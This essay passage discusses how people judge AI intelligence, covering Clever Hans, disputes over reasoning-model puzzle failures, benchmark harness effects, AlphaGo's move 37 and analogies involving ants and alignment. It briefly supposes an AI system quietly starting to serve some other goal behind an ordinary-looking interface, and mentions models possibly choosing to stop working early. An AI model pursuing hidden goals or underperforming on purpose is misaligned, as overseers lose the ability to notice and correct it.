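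There is also a danger of attributing concepts too freely. Cappelen and Dever describe someone who insists that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing. When a friend objects that rocks have no beliefs or intentions, the owner replies that rocks mean things in their own way, through the position of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever compare this with a society without money, which could still have a recession, perhaps as a slump in barter, though it would make no sense to say that its recessions consist of everybody needing a haircut. Similarly, an unfamiliar kind of meaning must serve at least some of the functions of meaning.

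That work gives people something to check. Suppose the AI system marks ten of the region's forty districts as gloobish, and the following year lifespans fall in nine of those ten but in only three of the other thirty. The researchers still cannot say what gloobishness is, but they have good evidence that the word refers to something. The rock's crystals would not pass that test. The system might be relying on some incidental clue, as the X-ray models partly did, so the researchers would want to repeat the test in another region with different hospitals.

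People can sometimes learn an unfamiliar concept from examples. In a study first released in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted patterns of play from AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, that seemed absent from human games. They showed positions illustrating these patterns, along with the program's moves, to four leading grandmasters, who all then did better on new positions of the same kind. The sample was very small, and chess suits this method unusually well because everyone can see the whole board.

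A new category is only mildly strange. In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund compares it to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before it. "Grue" is peculiar, but it is grammatically an ordinary adjective. Eklund reserves "alien" for languages with a different structure, such as one with nothing like nouns and adjectives, or one whose statements are neither true nor false. He believes such languages are possible, mainly because he has found no good argument that they are impossible.

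Eklund also raises the possibility that a chatbot's English would look like ours but have an alien structure because of how the machine processes it. He calls this speculation and says that it faces all sorts of problems. Everyday conversations with chatbots count against the more extreme versions. If someone asks a chatbot for a train time and then catches the train, the words meant something close enough to what they usually mean.

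Cappelen and Dever's hardest example is a map-making system that is free to redesign its own methods. It might abandon familiar geometry and mix places, times and political relations in one diagram, until nobody could recognise the result as a map. The test that worked for gloobishness would not apply directly, because the diagram does not sort anything into groups that people could count. People could still give the diagram to a second machine navigating the same territory. If that machine reaches places it could not reach without the diagram, the diagram contains information about the territory, even if no person can read it. But people would think to try this only if they already suspected the diagram was a map.

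## Does a foolish mistake show that a system is not intelligent?

A system can look foolish because observers cannot sense what it responds to, but sometimes it does make a mistake. Suppose the port program sends a ship to a berth where a dredger has been working all week. Even the harbour master's newest trainee would not have done that, and the lorry driver takes it as proof that the program is just a timetable. But the program beat the best human schedulers in 98 of 100 simulated weeks. How much the mistake should count against it depends on how often very able systems make mistakes of this kind.

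### Why able systems fail at easy tasks

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that able systems will make foolish mistakes often enough that a single one proves very little. They start from the idea that a system can be good at reaching goals in many different ways. AI systems differ from people in how they are built, how they learn and where their goals come from, so AI will probably be "strange" intelligence, with its own pattern of strengths and weaknesses. "Familiar" intelligence resembles ours, either outwardly in how it acts or inwardly in the processes it uses, so a chatbot that acts as we do can still be strange inwardly.

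A system that gets the same results as people by different means will tend to fail in different places. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to flight, which evolved separately in several groups of animals. Bats and dragonflies both fly, but not equally well in the same conditions. So even a very able system will sometimes fail at a task that people find easy. If able and weak systems both do this, one such failure is not much help in telling them apart.

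People make foolish mistakes too. In a well-known optical illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails. Simple measuring software would not make this mistake, but nobody concludes from the illusion that people lack general intelligence.

The argument has limits, because a long run of foolish errors across different tasks would be strong evidence that a system is weak. Suppose 30% of able systems and 60% of weak ones would fail a certain easy question. One failure then doubles the odds that the system is weak, and failures on five unrelated questions of this sort would multiply the odds by 32. Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim only that such errors prove little "on their own".

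A single failure also matters more when harder tasks depend on the step that failed. Long division requires subtraction, so a program that gets long divisions right but cannot subtract under any conditions must be getting its answers another way, perhaps from a stored list.

### The horse that answered sums

One success can be just as misleading as one foolish mistake. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, that answered sums by tapping a hoof. A commission that included a psychologist and a circus manager looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. Hans could answer even when von Osten was away.

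The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions to which they did not know the answer in some tests, and in others fitted Hans with blinkers so that the horse could not see the questioner. Hans mostly failed in both cases. Pfungst worked out that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up, without realising it, when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when they straightened up.

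So Hans could not do arithmetic, although the experts who examined him had thought he could. They had not noticed that he was better than they were at reading tiny movements.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a paper on interpreting AI performance, recommends checking whether a system that plainly does not think can match a score before treating that score as a sign of thought. A metronome that stopped when the questioner moved would have scored as well as Hans.

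### What a system does and what it can do

Psychologists describe such cases by separating performance from competence, a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well in an exam without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because of panic.

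When researchers test people, they allow that someone may succeed without having the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf say that with language models, researchers make almost only the first allowance, so they are suspicious of successes but take failures at face value. Researchers often do this because they reasonably want to avoid seeing a human mind in a machine, but the opposite bias also makes their judgement unfair.

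Millière and Rathkopf call one such bias "auxiliary oversight". It means assuming that a failed test always shows a missing ability, when the cause may be something else, such as an extra skill the test requires. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of finding out whether language models are sensitive to grammar. One was to ask a model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The other was to measure the probability the model assigned to each. Measuring probabilities often gave better results. Similarly, many people who would never say "every child have" would struggle with a question about grammar.

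*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with tests of whether a system can tell that someone holds a false belief. A model that has learned only to continue text may assign a higher probability to the right continuation than to a wrong one, even if it cannot answer in the required format.

A system may also get a question wrong because it can't do enough working before it answers, like a student who has to do a long sum without paper. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that could process a question internally for a few rounds or for many. One question was about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps, but "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

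Earlier learning can also interfere with a correct method. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that learned a general method for a kind of clock arithmetic. For a while it still got new sums wrong, because answers it had memorised earlier in training competed with the method.

Comparisons between people and AI systems are misleading when one gets more help than the other. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. Andrew Lampinen then noticed that only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When he put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

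### Rejecting a method because it is not ours

The other bias is "mechanistic chauvinism", denying that a system has an ability because it does not do the task the way people do. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that learns a general method of addition unlike the one taught in schools. They would call this model competent because its method works on new sums, but would not say the same of a model that relied on a huge table of memorised sums, since it would fail on any sum missing from the table.

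One argument for judging these models by human thinking is that people are the only undisputed example of thinking in language, and that the models learned from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf accept this as a starting point. But if we define a skill partly by how the human brain carries it out, no machine could have it, and no experiment would be relevant.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known recent argument about machine failure began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple tested "reasoning models", language models that write out their working before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make steadily larger:

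- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and ten need 1,023.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue counters in a row have to swap ends.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
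- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models did well on small puzzles, but as the puzzles grew, their accuracy fell and then collapsed to almost nothing. In the Tower of Hanoi this began at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing it mostly happened with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. The models also began to write less working around the point of collapse, although they had plenty of room left. Telling them the procedure for solving the puzzle did not help. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, which is odd for a system that is following a method. In the *Guardian*, Gary Marcus described AIs breaking down "over puzzles a child can do".

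Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, yet Apple had used that boat and marked the models as failing. Lawsen also argued that Apple's token limit was too low for the longer Tower of Hanoi solutions. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a full solution for 15 disks would need roughly 330,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one.

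Lawsen's point about River Crossing was right. The point about length was much weaker, because eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that the models chose to stop early. The test with programs is also weak evidence, because Lawsen ran few trials and the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise that a model could have memorised.

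In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible river-crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion because most failures had come earlier. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40. They also defended not letting the models run programs. They compared their tests to an integration problem set by a teacher, who already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can find it.

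### What later tests found

Later researchers removed the supposed obstacles one at a time. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river-crossing puzzles. The model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work, so the puzzle's size did not determine its difficulty.

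They then asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, to keep each answer short, but the model still failed at about eight disks or more. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let a model make one move, see the result and then make the next, and this did not delay the collapse either. So the length of the answer was not the main obstacle.

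A better explanation may be that small errors add up. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave models a simple rule for which disk to move at each step, and accuracy still collapsed on long sequences. They propose that the models do follow the rule, but that "attention", the process by which a model picks out the relevant earlier tokens, is slightly inaccurate. The inaccuracies accumulate, and the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. In one simple case their formula becomes

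accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task and r is a rate of noise. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100, 22% for 200 and 6% for 400. On a graph this looks like a system that suddenly stops being able to reason, but the system works in exactly the same way throughout.

The full formula, which has a second adjustable number, fitted most of the results from eight kinds of task and 200,000 prompts. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Netrapalli also works for Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models tested. But the idea led to a successful remedy, a prompt that made the model label each digit with its place in the number, which should make attention easier. With this prompt, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than Pro did with an ordinary one.

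Noise may not explain all of these mistakes. *LEAD* (2026) separates errors in choosing a move from errors in keeping track of the board. It finds that OpenAI's o4-mini failed in the Tower of Hanoi mostly because it chose bad moves, and in Checker Jumping mostly because it lost track of the board, especially where there were long rows of identical counters. Two equally bad scores can therefore have different causes.

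In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each request contained the strategy, the current position and the last move, and the model had to return only the next move. The system discarded badly formatted or very long answers and repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of any other.

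Voting greatly reduces the error rate. If the model is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes, the first move to lead by k votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). Without voting, a model that is right 999 times in 1,000 would almost certainly make a mistake within 10,000 moves. If its errors are independent, requiring a lead of three votes cuts its error rate to about one in a billion and gives it a 99.9% chance of finishing all the moves.

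This result shows that a system can fail a long task even though it can do each step, because nothing catches its mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so we can't tell from it whether the model could have discovered the strategy itself.

Apple's tests therefore showed that 2025 models were unreliable at long, exact sequences without outside checks. This is a real weakness, but it does not show that their reasoning was an illusion. The comparison with a child was also unfair. A child with a toy tower can see the disks after every move, while the models had to write out the whole solution without a board, and one slip meant failure. Many adults would probably fail at eight disks under those conditions.

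### Two scores for the same model

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, and the dispute about these scores is also about the conditions under which the system was tested. In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, Buntz (2026) explains that the games come without instructions, so a system has to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and plan.

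A harness sends the model a series of separate requests, and the model's work on one request is lost before the next unless the harness keeps it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The higher score also cost less to obtain, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

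Memory seems to have mattered more than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", but 34 points lower with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI had already given this explanation for an earlier failure. In July 2026 it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it said had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, did badly on these games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when the company retained the model's reasoning and turned on compression, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. This account deserves some suspicion because OpenAI was explaining its own product's bad score. The September result is better evidence because ARC Prize scored a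 new model under both conditions, after OpenAI had given its explanation.

The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models, because they all take the test in the same harness. In that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared 7.8% with 99.9% without mentioning that the harnesses were different.

The 99.9% score better shows what Astra can do when it can use its earlier work. It is also probably the fairer score to compare with people's, since human players don't forget everything except a few notes between moves. It is more relevant to a firm that plans to run Astra with OpenAI's memory features, while a firm whose own software lacks them should expect a result closer to the lower score.

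### Can every failure be excused?

A sceptic could object that this reasoning makes it impossible for a system to fail. If it does badly, its defenders can blame the prompt, then the time limit, then the harness, and nobody can check for an ability that the system never has to demonstrate.

The objection is right about excuses that nobody tests. But the Tower of Hanoi experiments show that an excuse can fail. If long answers had been the problem, shorter ones should have solved it, and they did not. A tester can build on what Beck did with the gibbons' strings:

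1. Name the factor that is supposed to have blocked the system, and predict how much better it will do without it.
2. Remove that factor and leave the rest of the task as hard as before.
3. Test again on new problems.
4. Give people the same handicap and see how much worse they do.

A defender should name the factor in advance. If a defender tries twenty useless remedies, each with a 5% chance of seeming to work by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to work. A report of one success would therefore mean very little if it left out the nineteen failures.

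The remedy must also not do the task itself. One check is to give the same remedy to a system known to be weak. If a weak model scored 99% with a certain harness, the harness would probably be doing the task.

The fourth step takes some judgement, because the same obstacle can be trivial for people and serious for a machine, or the other way round. If people also fail with the handicap, the original failure did not show that the machine lacks an ability people have. If people cope, they may be able to get round the obstacle in a way the machine cannot, or they may never have relied on what was taken away.

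The rule also applies to suspicious successes, and Pfungst more or less followed it. He identified what might be helping Hans, removed it and asked more questions.

Even a mistake that does not show a lack of intelligence can be a reason not to rely on a system. Suppose the port's engineers find that the program avoids dredgers whenever the notice arrives on the standard form, but that this notice came as a scanned letter. The harbour master then has no reason to think the program cannot plan around obstacles, but she should still check the berths herself until someone fixes the problem with letters.

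### Trying the rule on a shuffled alphabet

Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute to which this rule applies. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models could match or beat the average person at puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version also requires counting along an unfamiliar list, and that the models were bad at this.

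Suppose the new alphabet begins x, l, k, w, b, f, z, t. If "x l k" becomes "x l b", then "w b f" should become "w b t". If difficulty with counting explains why a model fails this puzzle, the model should also have trouble when asked which letter comes two places after f. The tester could remove the need to count by printing each letter's position number beside it. The model would still have to work out the analogy, which is that the last letter moves forward two places.

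If the model then solved new puzzles about as well as it does with the ordinary alphabet, difficulty with counting would explain most of the failure. If it could find the right letter when asked directly but still got the puzzles wrong, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation would be better supported. Webb's team instead let GPT-4 write and run code, and reported that it could then solve the shuffled puzzles. That supports the counting explanation, but numbered letters would be a cleaner test, because code can do more than count.

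The people in the comparison would need a handicap too. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that people may cope with the shuffled alphabet partly because they can look back at it. A tester could instead read it aloud a few times and have people solve the puzzles from memory. This would not match the model's situation exactly, since the model still has the alphabet in its prompt. But if people's scores also fell sharply while they could still solve the ordinary version, the shuffled puzzles would be a poor test of analogy for them as well.

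## What could a superhuman system be mistaken for?

A capable system sometimes makes a real mistake, as the port program did when it sent a ship to the dredger's berth. It can also make a good decision that looks like a mistake because no person would have made it. People could also mistake a superhuman system for noise, a natural process, an institution or ordinary software, though some of these confusions are much less likely with machines that people have built.

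### An error

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was of a familiar kind, but unusually far from the edge of the board. DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026), says in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. A contributor to the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37?* recalls that one commentator, Michael Redmond, put the stone on his display board and then moved it elsewhere, as if the person relaying the moves had clicked on the wrong point.

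AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose move 37, according to Google Arts & Culture. The program could estimate this because DeepMind had first trained it to imitate people. Google's *AlphaGo* says that the program's neural networks learned from 30 million moves by human experts, until they could predict the expert's move 57% of the time. The program then improved by playing thousands of games against itself. During a match, it used its predictions to choose which moves to consider, and looked ahead to see which of them led to wins. A move that people almost never play therefore started at a disadvantage. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* says that the program must have valued move 37 very highly to overcome this.

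The one-in-ten-thousand figure measured only how unusual the move was, and many terrible moves would have had equally low odds. AlphaGo separately estimated how likely each move was to win, while the commentators had to rely on a sense of good play learned from other people.

AlphaGo won the game, and opinion changed quickly. Haikara reported that Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to the program the previous October, called move 37 strange but beautiful. After the fourth game, beSUCCESS quoted the Korean commentator Song Taegon as saying that people had started to rethink moves. Ten years later, Hassabis described move 37 as decisive, because about a hundred moves afterwards the stone was in exactly the right place.

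Stronger Go programs have since made move 37 look less remarkable. A contributor to *What was so great about Move 37?* who says he is the main developer of one of them, KataGo, reports that modern programs' evaluation of the game barely changes around move 37, and that AlphaGo had other moves about equally good. A recent version of KataGo gives the move a probability of about 25% before looking ahead. That figure isn't directly comparable with one in ten thousand, because KataGo learned mainly from its own games rather than human ones. But it suggests the move was surprising mostly because of human habits. This later assessment is probably more reliable, since anyone can download KataGo and check it, while DeepMind has an interest in the more dramatic story.

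The opposite confusion arose in the fourth game, when AlphaGo made some baffling moves after Lee's brilliant 78th. *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google’s DeepMind AI* (2016) reports that commentators wondered whether these were mistakes or more strategies that would come good in the end. They were mistakes, and Kierulf explains in *Wishful Thinking* that AlphaGo tried to maximise its chance of winning and, once this chance fell, made threats that Lee could easily refute. According to a forum post by wineandgolover in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, one of AlphaGo's developers later discussed its 79th move as a blunder that the team had fixed. DeepMind's Hassabis (2016) said in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* that one early move in the fifth game looked like a mistake but could have been creative.

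The commentators misjudged individual moves, but they never doubted that a strong player had made them. Everyone also accepts the result of a Go game, so the confusion over move 37 lasted hours at most. Similar confusion could last much longer where results are slow or disputed, and it might never end if people overrule the system. If the person placing AlphaGo's stones had "corrected" move 37, as Redmond did on his display board, nobody would have found out that the move was good.

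### Noise

A message can look like noise because its sender has written it efficiently. In English, "u" nearly always follows "q", so a sender could leave out the "u" and the reader would lose almost nothing. If the sender removes everything a reader could predict, no pattern remains, and the result looks random to anyone who doesn't know the code.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, measured the information in a message as

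S = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible message and Σ adds up the results for all of them. With logarithms to base 2, the answer is in bits. Four equally likely messages carry 2 bits each. If the sender uses one of them half the time, another a quarter of the time and the other two an eighth of the time each, the average falls to 1.75 bits. Information is greatest when every message is equally likely.

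Lachmann, Newman and Moore apply this to light and radio in *The Physical Limits of Communication* (*American Journal of Physics*, 2004). They ask how much a sender can communicate with a fixed amount of energy. In a toy version, the sender distributes three units of energy among three slots, which allows ten arrangements. A sender who uses all ten equally often communicates the maximum, about 3.3 bits each time. Any given slot is then empty in four of the ten arrangements, and holds one unit in three of them, two units in two and all three units in one.

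If the energy comes from a warm object instead, heat shuffles it among the possible arrangements without favouring any of them, so over time the slots fill in the same proportions. A receiver who lacks the code therefore cannot tell whether the energy carries a message or just comes from a warm object.

The same reasoning works for real radiation, although photons, the particles of light, cost more energy at higher frequencies. In the most efficient message, the average number of photons in a state of energy ε is

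1 / (e^(ε/T) − 1)

where the energy budget determines T. Physicists already knew this formula as the one for black-body radiation, the glow of an ideal hot object, with T as its temperature. Looking harder for patterns would not help, because any pattern would mean that the sender had wasted some capacity.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a tube with perfectly reflecting walls and a sender who can arrange the light inside it in any way. No light is lost, and the receiver records everything about each photon, including its sideways position or motion. They call this "only a thought experiment" and do not show how to build it. If the receiver measures only the photons' energy, timing and polarisation, as real receivers mostly do, the best message has a spectrum that is easy to tell from an ordinary black body's. The same is true of a broadcast to receivers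 in unknown places. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) adds that when the receiver is too far away to catch the whole beam, the best spectrum is not a black body's.

A perfect black body would also stand out among the stars. *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) points out that real stars contain elements that absorb particular colours. A survey of 789,593 spectra found only 17 stars that matched a perfect black body to within about 1%. An efficient sender would also avoid frequencies that the gas between the stars absorbs, which would leave sharp-edged gaps in its signal where natural light fades gradually.

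The same work describes a more realistic way for a message to pass unnoticed. Many searches for laser signals use detectors that cannot separate flashes less than a billionth of a second apart, but engineers can already make far shorter pulses. A source about as bright in our sky as the nearest sunlike star could send more than a billion bits a second in such pulses, and the detector would register only steady light. A sender who wanted attention would instead choose a signal that is clearly artificial. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) notes that a signal with a narrower range of frequencies than any hot gas could emit must come from technology.

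All this concerns a message from an unknown source. If two ports' programs exchanged compressed updates, an engineer would see what looked like random numbers on the cable, but she would know which machines had sent them. She could also block the updates for a day and see whether the schedules got worse.

### A natural process

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem wrote several works about an intelligence that people cannot distinguish from nature. In his novel *His Master's Voice* (1968), a dealer sells recordings of a stream of particles from space as tables of random numbers, until a customer complains that the second batch repeats the first. The repetition leads to a huge secret project to decode the stream. The scientists use a small part of it to make a strange substance, but they never establish what it means, and some come to suspect that it has a natural cause.

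In Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961), scientists argue for generations about whether an ocean that covers a planet, and seems to keep the planet's orbit stable, is a mind or only a very odd organism. In his book-length essay *Summa Technologiae* (1964), Lem considers why astronomers have seen no "miracles", meaning phenomena that only cosmic-scale engineering could explain. His story *The New Cosmogony* (1971) gives one possible answer. It is written as a Nobel Prize lecture, whose speaker claims that ancient civilisations settled on the laws of physics when they rebuilt the universe.

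The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf similarly speculates in *Is Physical Law an Alien Intelligence?* (2016) that very advanced life might become indistinguishable from physics. It might live in dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity, or cause effects that we explain with natural laws.

Scharf offers this as speculation, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against it. If an intelligence could be responsible for any law that physicists discover, then no discovery can make its existence more or less likely. The idea does show that the search for miracles assumes we know what nature does when left alone. People know that a data centre is artificial and when it was switched on, so they are more likely to mistake its effects for natural ones than to mistake the system itself for part of nature. Residents near the port, for example, might attribute quieter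 roads to a mild winter.

### An institution

An intelligence might also be hard to notice because it is spread across many machines and people. Nonzero's *Artificial Intelligence and the Noosphere* recounts that the French priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who died in 1955, wrote of a "brain of brains" in which individual humans were the neurons. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports that the economist Glen Weyl thinks collective superintelligence has existed for thousands of years.

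In what she calls the Global Brain Argument, Schneider expects savant or superintelligent systems to spread across the internet and join up with leading apps and search engines. She thinks people become part of such a system when information flows both ways between them and it, as already happens on social media, where users supply data and the algorithms influence what they see and believe. She suggests that a superintelligence may be more like an economy or a flock of birds than the Terminator.

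No single part of such a system would show its intelligence. Schneider compares us to an ant that has no conception of how its colony works, although both ant and colony are intelligent in their own way. She also describes a practical obstacle, the "network identification problem". One app can serve several networks at once, and some parts of those networks may be secret, so even specialists may be unable to tell where a network begins and ends. She concludes that an early global brain may already exist "beneath our radar".

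But the difficulty of detecting something is no reason to believe it exists. Schneider says she cannot tell whether a global brain exists today, and claims only that she expects one within five to ten years. She needs evidence that the network pursues its own goals, as well as being large and complicated.

James's test, which is whether a thing reaches the same end when something blocks its usual path, would help, but a river can pass it too. When a landslide blocks a river, the water rises until it can flow to the sea by another route, and nobody credits the river with a plan. More impressively, markets can respond to an obstacle before anyone meets it. If a canal's owners announce that it will close next month, freight prices change and ships take another route in advance. That looks slightly intelligent if intelligence is defined broadly as using information to reach goals, so resembling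 an economy doesn't count against a global brain. But an observer has to show what the network does beyond what its members are each trying to do.

### Ordinary software

People may also stop noticing a superhuman system because it works. This is close to the AI effect, except that the system becomes part of routine work without anyone having argued about whether it is intelligent.

AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, a problem scientists had worked on for 50 years. Hassabis reports that DeepMind put predictions for 200 million proteins into a free database, and that more than three million researchers use it. A malaria vaccine researcher can look up a protein there much as she would a town in an atlas. AlphaFold also had no human champion to beat, because nobody is an expert at predicting protein shapes by eye, as the opening post of *What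 was so great about Move 37?* observes.

A user who sees no intelligence in the AlphaFold database is mostly right, because it contains answers that AlphaFold computed earlier. AlphaFold's makers knew what it had achieved, and two of them won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Failing to recognise the intelligence would matter more if the system were still making decisions through an ordinary-looking interface. A shipping clerk who reads berth times from a web page may not know that a program recalculates them every minute. If its decisions slowly got worse, or began to serve some other goal, she would not know there was a program to supervise.

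### What ants can and cannot tell us

People often explain superintelligence by saying it would be to us as we are to ants. Ants live among people and respond to what people do, but presumably no ant has ever recognised a person as intelligent. The comparison suggests that a superintelligence might surround us while we noticed only unexplained events.

Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* explores alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, by imagining that ants have somehow made humans serve them. It presents seven short memoirs by such humans.

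In the first scenario, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When the ants start dying of a disease, the humans cannot help, because none of their tasks led them to study disease. In the second, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they farm anteaters across much of the land and release them beside the ants. In the fifth, the humans know that a fungus is killing the ants, but the rules allow only actions that ants could recognise. They may lead an infected ant away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In the seventh, a council of humans is trying to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and has decided to send some ants travelling at close to the speed of light.

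The memoirs illustrate how a more intelligent party can have options that the other could never have thought of. The ants could not have foreseen anteater farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. Conitzer says he needs the analogy because any option a human author can describe is one that a human has thought of, which makes direct examples impossible.

He is writing about control, but the fifth memoir also applies to recognition. An ant that could judge the humans would see them leading sick ants away, as an ant might. It would rate them as rather good ants and miss that they were acting on a theory of infection. People who judge a system only by the actions they understand could underrate it in the same way.

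The analogy cannot show that any AI system will ever be so far above us. Conitzer assumes this for the sake of argument and discusses two other possibilities. AI might surpass people by a smaller margin, so that we could still follow it with effort and help. Or it might be vastly better than us in only some respects, which he finds more realistic. He mentions, as possible evidence that some things are beyond us, that physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century.

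That example also shows how people differ from ants. Physicists use quantum theory to predict experiments very accurately, whether or not they find it intuitive. We can write things down, build instruments and compare one year with another. If an antifungal saved an ant colony, the ants could not look up how many had died the year before. A hospital could notice that an AI system's patients were living longer, and would have reason to investigate, even if no doctor understood the treatment. So people can detect some abilities they do not understand, though they may misjudge how great those abilities are.

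The analogy also leaves out that AI is, in Conitzer's words, "of our own creation", whereas ants did not create us. He says this doesn't matter for his purposes, which is fair, because he is asking what an aligned superintelligence would do, not how it came about. But it matters a great deal for whether people would recognise a superintelligence.

### Why the makers would expect intelligence

Engineers who build an AI system are trying to make something intelligent, so they will hardly be surprised if they succeed. They are not in the position of an ant that meets a human by accident, or an astronomer who picks up a strange signal and has no idea whether anyone sent it.

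Developers choose what a system is for. Engineers who build a program to manage a port know that it should reduce waiting times, whereas someone watching the ocean in Lem's *Solaris* has to guess its goal before judging whether it succeeds. Many of today's systems are also trained largely on human writing, so people can question them in ordinary language. Building and running a system costs money, so whoever pays for it will want to know what it does and would complain if it produced only noise.

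Developers also measure their systems, usually before the public sees them. Before AlphaGo played Lee, it had lost only one of 500 games against other Go programs, according to Google, and had beaten Fan Hui 5–0. Given that record, nobody could seriously believe it played at random, however odd move 37 looked.

These expectations affect what people should conclude from a given piece of evidence. Suppose an astronomer thinks there is one chance in a million that a certain star's light contains a message. She then sees a pattern that is five times as likely with a message as without one. She should now put the chance at only about one in 200,000. An engineer who starts out 90% sure that a new model is intelligent, and sees evidence of the same strength, should become about 98% sure. If the engineer instead saw the model make a foolish mistake that halved the odds that it was intelligent, her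 confidence should fall only to about 82%.

This is a strong reply to most of the confusions described so far, because the builders of a superhuman system would be very unlikely to miss that it was intelligent. They could still badly misjudge how able it was. Internal tests had made AlphaGo's makers confident before the match, but one of them, Chris Maddison, told Haikara that the overwhelming feeling at the press conference after the first game was shock. Everyone knew from the Fan Hui match that AlphaGo could play, but they had not expected it to improve so much in five months.

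### Which cases escape this reply?

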